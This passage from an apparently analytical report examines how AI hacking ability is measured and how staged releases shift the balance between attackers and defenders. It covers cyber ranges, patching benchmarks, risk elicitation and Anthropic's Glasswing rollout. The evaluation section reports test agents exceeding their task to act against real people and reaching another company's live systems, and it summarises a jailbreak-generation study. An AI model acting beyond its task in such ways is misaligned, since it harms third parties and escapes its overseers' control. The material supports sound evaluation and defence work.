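| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 | 2.94 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 | 1.31 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 | 2.17 | 23% |

A head start won in 80 to 95 per cent of draws. But the longest head start and the largest gain were for o4-mini, by far the weakest of the four new models. It is hard to believe that o4-mini needed a head start twice as long as Mythos Preview did. The game produces this result because low success rates stretch the race over many weeks, and every exploit does the same damage however weak the AI model behind it. The rates also come from AI models' test results, so the calculation hardly accounts for a skilled gang that could find flaws without any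 AI. The game can help a company choose between ways of releasing a dangerous model, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous enough to need a head start.

A different kind of model shows a similar problem with equal progress. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats flaws as a queue, in which new ones keep arriving and each leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. When AI made arrivals, attacks and patches all four times faster, exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. They rose to 13.23 when AI sped up everything except patching.

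The increase from 2.06 to 8.24 is less alarming than it looks, because it depends on AI also quadrupling the supply of flaws, and the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so in the long run attackers should exploit at least 2.5, not 2.06. The example is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

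### How many flaws, and how fast?

The windows of 12 and 24 weeks depend heavily on the rule that each side attempts one step a week. Defenders need an average of 10.2 weeks to fix one flaw, so two flaws take 20.3 weeks, and the best window grows nearly in proportion to the number of flaws. Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, fixed 271 Firefox flaws before the public release. Fixing them one at a time, at 10.2 weeks each, would have taken more than 50 years.

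Real defenders work on many flaws at once, and this changes the sums completely. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who tests an AI system for N possible attacks and repairs whatever turns up. If every remaining attack has at least a chance ε of being found in each round, and repairs last, then the defender has covered all N with probability 1 − δ after

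t = log(N/δ)/ε

rounds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a hundred attacks take 77 rounds and a thousand take 100. Ten times the work adds less than a third to the time. If patching a large program were like this, the best window would grow only slowly with the number of flaws.

This doesn't always hold, because people have to check and install the fixes. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models what happens when flaws come in faster than an organisation can deal with them, and finds that backlogs grow, staff get worse at picking out the urgent cases, and systems stay exposed for longer. Defenders in that position need a longer window or more programmers.

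Patching times also vary more than they would if flaws had a fixed chance of being patched each week. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays were much more common than such a model predicts. A window based on average patching times would close before some flaws were patched.

A week is a long time for attackers. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that in one dataset the average time from a flaw's publication to the first public exploit fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in the first half of 2026. The latest figure is biased downwards, because flaws from 2026 that will take a year to exploit can't be in the data yet. Even so, attackers in the game need at least two weeks to turn an unknown flaw into an exploit, and at least one more to exploit a patch.

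Attackers with Mythos Preview have an estimated 0.29 chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit. Anthropic reports that the model, on its own, built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches (44 per cent), though this test is not equivalent to a week of real attacks. Landolt and colleagues found that the weekly rate of turning patches into exploits had the least influence on their results, partly because it was close to the rate for writing an exploit from scratch. A much higher rate could matter more.

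Attackers may not have to wait for the patch to ship, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such Firefox fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000. If attackers can do this with models they already have, withholding a newer one achieves little after the fix is public. This would shorten the best window to about the time defenders need to write and test their patches.

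### How long attackers stay behind

In the game, attackers use the previous model until the window closes, but the real gap between attackers' and defenders' models depends on what other companies release. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. A 12-week window is shorter than the four-to-seven-month gap, but a 24-week window, about five and a half months, might not be.

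The gap can also close suddenly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws but scored below them on a test of writing exploits. Its developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. The best window therefore can't be longer than the expected lag.

The risk of a leak also shortens the best window, because later weeks are less useful if attackers may already have the restricted model. If, to take an invented figure, they have a 2 per cent chance of getting it each week, the chance that they still don't have it is 78 per cent after 12 weeks and 62 per cent after 24.

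The attackers in the game care only about doing damage, and attacking costs them nothing. Landolt and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on the harm. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker weighs the expected gain against the cost of searching, and gives up if the cost is higher. Against attackers like that, a head start could help defenders more than its effect on the race suggests, because fixing enough flaws might deter some attackers altogether. However, the game also gives defenders one large advantage, because they can always see how far the attackers have got.

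Much real harm doesn't depend on who finds new software flaws first. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that attackers exploited a software flaw in 20 per cent of breaches and abused login details in 22 per cent. Many of the exploited flaws were old and already had a patch. A head start in finding new flaws doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords, and it does little to protect hospitals that haven't installed last year's updates.

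### A company that cares about defenders

The payoff gives damage to defenders the same weight as losses to the company. Real companies lose customers and revenue when they delay a release, but other people bear most of the damage from cyberattacks. With two flaws, defenders gain 3.48 from the 24-week window and the company loses 1.2. A company that gave defenders' welfare about a third of that weight would gain nothing from the window compared with releasing the model to everyone immediately, though it might still choose a shorter window.

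Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the window a company chooses may fall short of what would be best for society, and they leave how to align the two to future work. The delay cost also leaves out what the public loses by waiting, such as the model's use in medicine. Counting that loss could justify a shorter window than defenders would like.

### Where the success rates come from

Nobody has measured how often Mythos Preview turns a flaw into an exploit in a given week. Landolt and colleagues estimated such rates by having another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, GPT-5.1 read each AI model's published test results and estimated that model's chance of success at each step. This is an automated version of the Delphi method, in which experts make private estimates, read an anonymous summary of the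 group's reasoning and then revise their estimates.

Two of the researchers behind the game had developed the automated version. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested it on questions with known answers by asking panels of simulated experts to predict how well AI agents had scored on hacking tests. The predictions of two leading models had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores, but the ranges that the simulated experts gave contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

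The simulated experts are also less independent than five people would be. In a replication of a study on ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay), different personas on the same AI model ended up only 0.5 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.4 points.

This matters for the claim that a head start is best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, because the draws depend on how much the five personas disagreed. If they all make the same mistake, the test can't detect it. Suppose every rate should be twice as high. With Mythos Preview, attackers would then need 3.5 weeks and defenders 5.6, and the best window would probably shrink by about half. A head start could still be the right choice, but a company that waited 12 weeks would have waited too long.

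### From test scores to expected losses

Other researchers have tried to estimate the harm directly. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked how likely a criminal gang is to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They showed cybersecurity experts five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the gang's chance of success with that model's help.

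The experts were told in advance that the chance without AI was 25 per cent. They estimated that it would be 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve all the exercises. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers also had to exclude the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

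Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each they calculated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small increases in several factors can produce a large increase in expected loss, because the factors are multiplied together. In an invented case, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by a fifth, the loss more than doubles, to $20.7 million.

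The AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine cases and lowered it in the other two, which were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and whose ranges were narrower than those in the original data. Some of the decrease is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

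Simulated experts supplied most of the estimates because collecting them from human experts is slow and expensive. Nine of the 43 people the researchers approached took part, and they covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller businesses. That alone required up to 50 estimates from each person. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

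More human experts would help, but participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that useful estimates require people who know both the field of harm and AI development, and that such people are very rare. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an attempt to use tests of AI models to estimate the probability and damage of bioterrorism. That attempt also relied on expert judgement, and it had far fewer past attacks to draw on than estimates for cybersecurity do.

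These estimates cover much more of the harm than the race between patch and exploit does, including phishing and the number of people who attempt attacks. But they count only what attackers gain and assume that defences stay the same, so they leave out the defensive half of the balance.

The two approaches could be combined, since Landolt and colleagues note that putting money values on damage and delay would let their game express the best window in economic terms. But the best window depends on the ratio between those values. If a week of attacks were valued at a tenth of what they assumed, a 24-week delay would count as 12 units of damage and prevent 3.48, so the company should release much sooner. If it were valued at ten times what they assumed, the same delay would count as only 0.12 units. Human and simulated experts have already differed by that much about ransomware.

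## What can tests before release show?

Calculations like these depend on the accuracy of their inputs, many of which come from test results. In a pre-release evaluation, a developer or an outside body gives the model a set of tasks and records how many it completes. Judging the balance also requires figures for defenders, including how quickly they can use the model's help, but testers have put most of their effort into measuring attack ability.

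### Breaking into a simulated company

Early tests of hacking ability used puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a small program to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on from these puzzles because they were unrealistic and too simple, and hardly represented defenders who watch for intruders. AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work its way through.

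One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that by July the strongest American models were succeeding six or seven times in ten. A range that the best models usually complete can't show how much better the next model is, so AISI built harder ranges.

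AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from the hardest test so far. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The US firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Each model started with no login details, on a computer that could reach the network. AISI told it to recover a secret that would give it control of the research section's Windows computers, and gave it no hints.

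| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The fastest run took about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

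AISI planted a way in when it built The Last Ones, but not when it built Zero Energy. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, it would have been unclear whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable vulnerability. Two models got through, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is evidence about that model's ability. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

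### How far the result carries

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the NCSC's observation from March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A team with 15 hours to spot a noisy intruder might well have removed it. The lack of a team is also unusual, because a company that can afford such a carefully designed network would usually pay somebody to watch it.

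Other conditions made the task easier. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. Real networks have mistakes like that too, but the result doesn't show that the models could have succeeded against the network AISI meant to build. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

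AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the models' results. The test network also had no real users, old equipment or cloud services. Old equipment gives an attacker more weaknesses to exploit, while cloud services have different defences, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier to break into than the test network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, all of which were on the same network. This shows that it can reliably beat Zero Energy, but is much weaker evidence about how many of the world's networks it could beat.

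For a judgement about the balance, the most useful change would be to add defenders and vary which side has the new model. Suppose, to invent some figures, that attackers succeeded this often:

| | Defenders have the old model | Defenders have the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have the old model | 20% | 5% |
| Attackers have the new model | 80% | 35% |

Giving the new model to everyone would raise the attackers' success rate from 20 to 35 per cent, while giving it only to defenders would lower the rate to 5 per cent. Zero Energy reports a figure similar to the bottom left one, except that its defenders had neither an AI model nor staff. A developer that saw only the 80 per cent would know that the model was dangerous, but not what to do about it.

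### When a model fails the test

A test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that it is safe. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 and did not expect any amount of investment to change it soon (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

Part of the reason is that testers may make too few attempts to see a success. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into some network on each attempt. It has a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of failing twelve times in a row, so a tester could easily conclude that it can't break in. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 50 attempts would come to $8,400, which many criminal gangs could afford.

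Tests on real software have a similar problem. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

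A failure on the "elite" challenges is weak evidence of a limit on what the new model can do, because the difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for AI models. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three levels.

An assessor needs to compare a model with existing ones to estimate its marginal risk, but the result can also depend on the test. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which looked much closer to the leading models on one test than on another. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts. The other test involved writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never managed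 to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Tests can do harm as well. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. In a worse case in July, models that OpenAI was testing reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Cutting models off from the internet makes tests safer, but also less like a real attack.

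### Testing the safeguards

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with hacking. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, and it is close to what attackers would get from a model with open weights, since they can remove the safeguards themselves. People who use a model through the company's servers have to get past the safeguards first, so an assessor of that kind of release needs to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

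Such measures can mislead. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues tested this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) by using small AI models to generate jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They sent 225 each to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, asking for explosives instructions, a fraudulent email and help with hacking. Another AI model then judged which jailbreaks had worked.

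The automatic judge counted 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude as successes. One of the researchers read those answers and found nothing in them that a person could use to do harm. The judge had often given credit for refusals written in the format the attacker had asked for. Manual review lowered GPT-4o's figure from 60.9 to 45.8 per cent, so the automatic scores had made the two models look far more alike than they were.

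Only one person read the answers, once, and kept no record of individual decisions. Two automatic graders with a stricter scoring guide scored Claude at 5 and 12 per cent instead of zero, though they also found a wide gap between the models. Both models are now old, but the mistake is still easy to make, because a company with thousands of answers to check will want to use an AI model to check them.

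### Scoring attack and defence on the same software

BountyBench, a test that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published in 2025, measures both offence and defence. It uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which people had paid rewards ranging from $10 to $30,485. An AI agent (a model with tools that let it act by itself) has to find a flaw, exploit one that the testers describe to it, or patch one. A patch counts only if it stops the known attack and the software still works.

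| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Agents the researchers built | 40–67.5% | 45–60% |

Codex CLI's scores of 90 per cent for patching and 32.5 per cent for exploiting both start from a flaw that somebody has already found, so they don't show by themselves that it helps defenders more than attackers. In these first results, no agent found more than 5 per cent of the flaws by itself. Out of 1,000 flaws, an agent that found 5 per cent and patched 90 per cent of those would patch 45 and leave 955 in place. Today's models are far better at finding flaws, but scores that start from a known flaw still don't measure that ability.

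The gap between the scores also depends on the tools. Codex CLI and Claude Code are programming assistants, so it isn't surprising that they are good at repairing code. The researchers' own agents were about equally good at both tasks. Even equal scores wouldn't mean the two sides were balanced, because users still have to install the patch.

It makes more sense to look at how both scores change from one model to the next. If a new model raised the exploit score from 40 to 80 per cent and the patch score from 85 to 90, it would mostly add to what attackers can do, even though its patch score would still be higher than its exploit score.

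The pattern can reverse in other kinds of software. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench in February 2026 to test models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Agents did better at exploiting flaws than at finding or patching them. An attacking agent had a clear goal and could keep trying until it had taken the money, while a defending agent had to find every flaw and fix it without breaking anything else. A patching score from one kind of software is therefore a poor guide to defence in general.

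AISI has also tested defence outside the laboratory. For two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for wrong settings in a trial copy of its research platform. The models found several real problems, which the staff fixed. This comes closer to actual defence than a benchmark does, because it led to repairs to a system that people depend on. But unlike a small hospital, AISI had experts in both AI and security who were free to change the system.

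### From a patch to a protected computer

Even a perfect patching score would not show how many computers end up protected, because it does not cover any of the steps after the patch is written. Before installing the patch, users may have to test whether it breaks anything or wait until the system can go offline.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied what holds defenders back when they try to use AI. It reviewed the literature, interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. The obstacles it reports in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) are mostly mundane. AI tools cost money, are hard to connect to existing systems, and can give attackers new ways in. Organisations lack people who know how to use them. Companies don't share enough data about attacks, and rules differ from one regulator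 to another.

GAO also suggests precautions, such as having a person approve any important action before an AI tool takes it. This guards against the mistakes by defenders' agents that worried Withers, but it also slows defenders down. A test in which the model installs its own fixes without approval would therefore overstate how fast many organisations could install them.

Some of the weaknesses that attackers use can be fixed without a patch. GAO describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into many devices. Reportedly, the attacker used stolen login details, and the devices had weak passwords and no second login step. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that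 AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

GAO's list is useful for knowing what to measure, but it doesn't give the number of days each obstacle adds. A developer could get some idea of these delays by giving the model to a few ordinary hospitals or water companies before release and recording how long they take from the first warning to the last installed fix.

### Trials with people

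A different kind of test measures what people can do with the model. In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups that attempt the same tasks. One group can use AI models, while the other can use only what was available before, usually the internet. Because the groups were split at random, a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

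*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers had published their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the whole series, against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to mean anything. The group with AI had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, at 68.8 against 55.3 per cent, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

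This result is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The volunteers were also novices, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more because they can carry out the advice.

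The trial is still a useful correction to written tests. In OpenAI's August 2025 evaluation of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which Zhang describes, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and one of OpenAI's open-weight models was only 1.2 points behind its best closed model. In the laboratory, most novices with a chatbot still couldn't finish, although one might have expected from those scores that they would do nearly as well as experts.

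Trials are slow, however. This one ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested. A company that plans to release a model next month can't wait for a trial. At best, it can test the model on written questions and use older trials to guess how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

The same design would work for defenders. Researchers could give a new model to 30 randomly chosen hospitals, leave another 30 with their usual tools, and record how many days each takes to protect 90% of its computers after a serious flaw becomes public. That number would include delays caused by costs, missing skills and approval procedures. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing either the offensive or the defensive abilities of generative AI, so researchers would first have to agree on what to count. In biology,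 they might measure how quickly a health agency with the model identifies an outbreak or designs a test for it, which a count of correct answers about viruses can't show.

### Is it the model or the tools around it?

An AI model used for attack or defence almost always works inside what developers call a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and checks its results. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

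Riegler and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They built a system around it that searched code for suspicious patterns, drew on a hand-written collection of exploits, and confirmed each flaw by running the program and watching for memory errors. The system found all nine flaws the researchers planted in a program. Without the handcrafted parts, the same model did not make the program crash using any of the nine flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two of them.

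The experiment was small, and planted flaws are much easier to prepare for than unknown ones. The two results also don't show how many flaws the handcrafted parts would have found without an AI model. If they would have found eight of the nine, the experiment was more a test of the scanning program than of AI. It does show that crediting the model with all nine would be a mistake.

AgentFlow, a system that automatically rewrites harnesses to improve them, provides a larger example. Riegler and colleagues report that a single model can complete from 20 to 80 per cent of the tasks on a public benchmark, depending on the harness. AgentFlow also improved a harness for an open-weight model until the model found ten unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which were critical. This took 192 specialised processors a week, so not every criminal could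 copy it, but a government or a rich gang could.

It is hard to judge a model on its own, because its test score also depends on the harness. Suppose a company will restrict a model if it solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. With the company's harness the model solves 20 per cent, so the company publishes the weights. Three months later somebody shares a better harness, and the same model solves 80 per cent. The company tested the model correctly, but would have restricted it if it had known about the later result.

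A score from one harness should be read as the least a model can do. A company can get closer to the true limit by trying the best public harnesses, spending more on each attempt and having skilled people guide the model. These tests can't cover tools that nobody has built yet, so the company should add a margin for later improvement and repeat the tests when the tools change. If it releases the weights openly, it has to get the margin right before release, because it can't tighten access after a bad result as it could with a model on its own servers.

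Outside testers can also underestimate other companies' models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI did not adjust its test set-up to suit open-weight models and acknowledges that their scores may be slightly too low. If they are, an assessor who uses them as the baseline would overestimate what a new model adds.

Better harnesses can also help defenders. For example, the browser's maker could fix the ten flaws. Whether defenders keep up depends on how quickly they adopt new tools, and GAO's findings on cost, skills and integration suggest that many will be slow to do so.

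### Which attackers does the test represent?

Every test rests on assumptions about the attacker, and these are often left unstated. When a model works alone, as on Zero Energy, the result applies to an attacker who gives the model a goal and then leaves it to work. Results from expert probing apply to skilled attackers, and results from a trial with students apply to beginners. Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker they have in mind before they test, for the same reason that medical researchers register a trial before running it. Otherwise a developer can look at the results first and then decide which attackers it was worried about.

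Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes:

- technical skill
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- how well the group is organised
- the equipment and infrastructure it has
- money
- how long it is prepared to work on the attack

The attributes make it easier to see which attackers a test result covers. A laboratory trial with novices measures how much a model helps people with little knowledge and a few weeks to spend, but not how much it would help a group with one trained virologist, a rented laboratory and two years. In February 2026, Anthropic was fairly specific about the attackers it meant when it said that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A reader can then ask how many such programmes exist and what else they could use.

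Even if each of the six attributes in a profile had only three levels, there would be 729 possible attackers, so a developer still has to choose a handful to test for and could choose badly. There is also no evidence yet that developers who use Zhang's scheme predict misuse better than those who don't. The scheme still seems worth using, mainly because it lets outsiders see which attackers a company left out.

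The scheme covers only attackers, and a judgement about the balance needs the same information about the defenders they are likely to choose.

### The evidence a judgement would need

| Evidence | What exists |
|---|---|
| How much further attackers get than with earlier models | Good comparisons on simulated networks, mostly without active defenders |
| How well the model finds, exploits and patches the same flaws | Tests such as BountyBench, for selected software |
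| How often attacks succeed when defenders also have the model | A few small experiments |
| How much the model helps particular kinds of people do harm | A laboratory trial with novices, using models from mid-2025 |
| How much the model helps ordinary defenders | Case studies such as AISI's, but no accepted way to score the help |
| How long defenders take to install fixes | Past averages for some industries, not results with the new model |
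| How much better tools could make the model | Comparisons of existing harnesses, and guesses about future ones |

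## How does the form of release change the balance?

Developers of the strongest AI models now usually decide who gets which version, and in what order, rather than simply publishing or withholding a model. Anthropic released its Mythos models this way in 2026. In April it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders only. In June it released a public version, Fable 5, which blocks hacking work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In August it put the successor, Mythos 5, inside security products that return only results, such as patches. In October it opened the Mythos models to security professionals who pass a check.

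### Defenders first

The April programme was Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, arguing that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely, so defenders needed a head start. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for good security.

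The best-documented results come from Mozilla, whose account Schneier (2026) quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. A search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and a later search with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Anyone who installs the update gets those fixes without using the model.

Many of the 271 flaws were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271, though evidently nobody had reported them.

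The search didn't find everything, either. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that in November, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. Even so, a head start with one model mainly protects against attackers whose models are about as good, and defenders need another head start when a much stronger model arrives.

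Most software makers are also slower than Mozilla. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to the company's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that this turned up 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90 per cent, so false alarms were not the main problem.

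Fixing the flaws lagged behind finding them. Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of them (6 per cent) had a confirmed patch, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. That share should have risen since, because makers usually have 90 days. But many of these projects depend on volunteers, and a model that finds flaws faster than they can read the reports adds to their backlog before it improves their software.

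### Who was left out

Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those given access.

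For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places, but it means that a regional hospital gets access late or not at all, however badly it needs help. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need tools like these.

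The choice of partners also affects which security firms succeed commercially, because a firm without the model may be unable to match the products of one that has it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after it launched Glasswing. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking and biology to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so an attacker gets the weaker model's help unless they get around the safeguards.

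A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general access. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. With Fable 5, it seems to have given up some precision. Dianne Penn, head of product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

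Imprecise safeguards mostly block defenders, because defenders outnumber attackers. Suppose defenders send a model 10,000 requests that look like hacking and attackers send 100. A safeguard that blocks 95 per cent of the attackers' requests and 10 per cent of the defenders' would block 95 requests from attackers and 1,000 from defenders. More than nine in ten of the blocked requests would be legitimate, even though the safeguard is good at telling the two groups apart.

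Security staff were already complaining about this in the spring. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into new restrictions in April, after Anthropic released Opus 4.7. A developer can reduce the problem by making its safeguards more accurate, or by identifying users and relaxing the safeguards for those it trusts. Anthropic has done some of the former in biology, where it revised Fable 5's safeguards to cut false alarms, but for computer security it has mostly relied on identifying trusted users and relaxing the safeguards for them.

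### Checking who is a defender

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, all of which include the Mythos models:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
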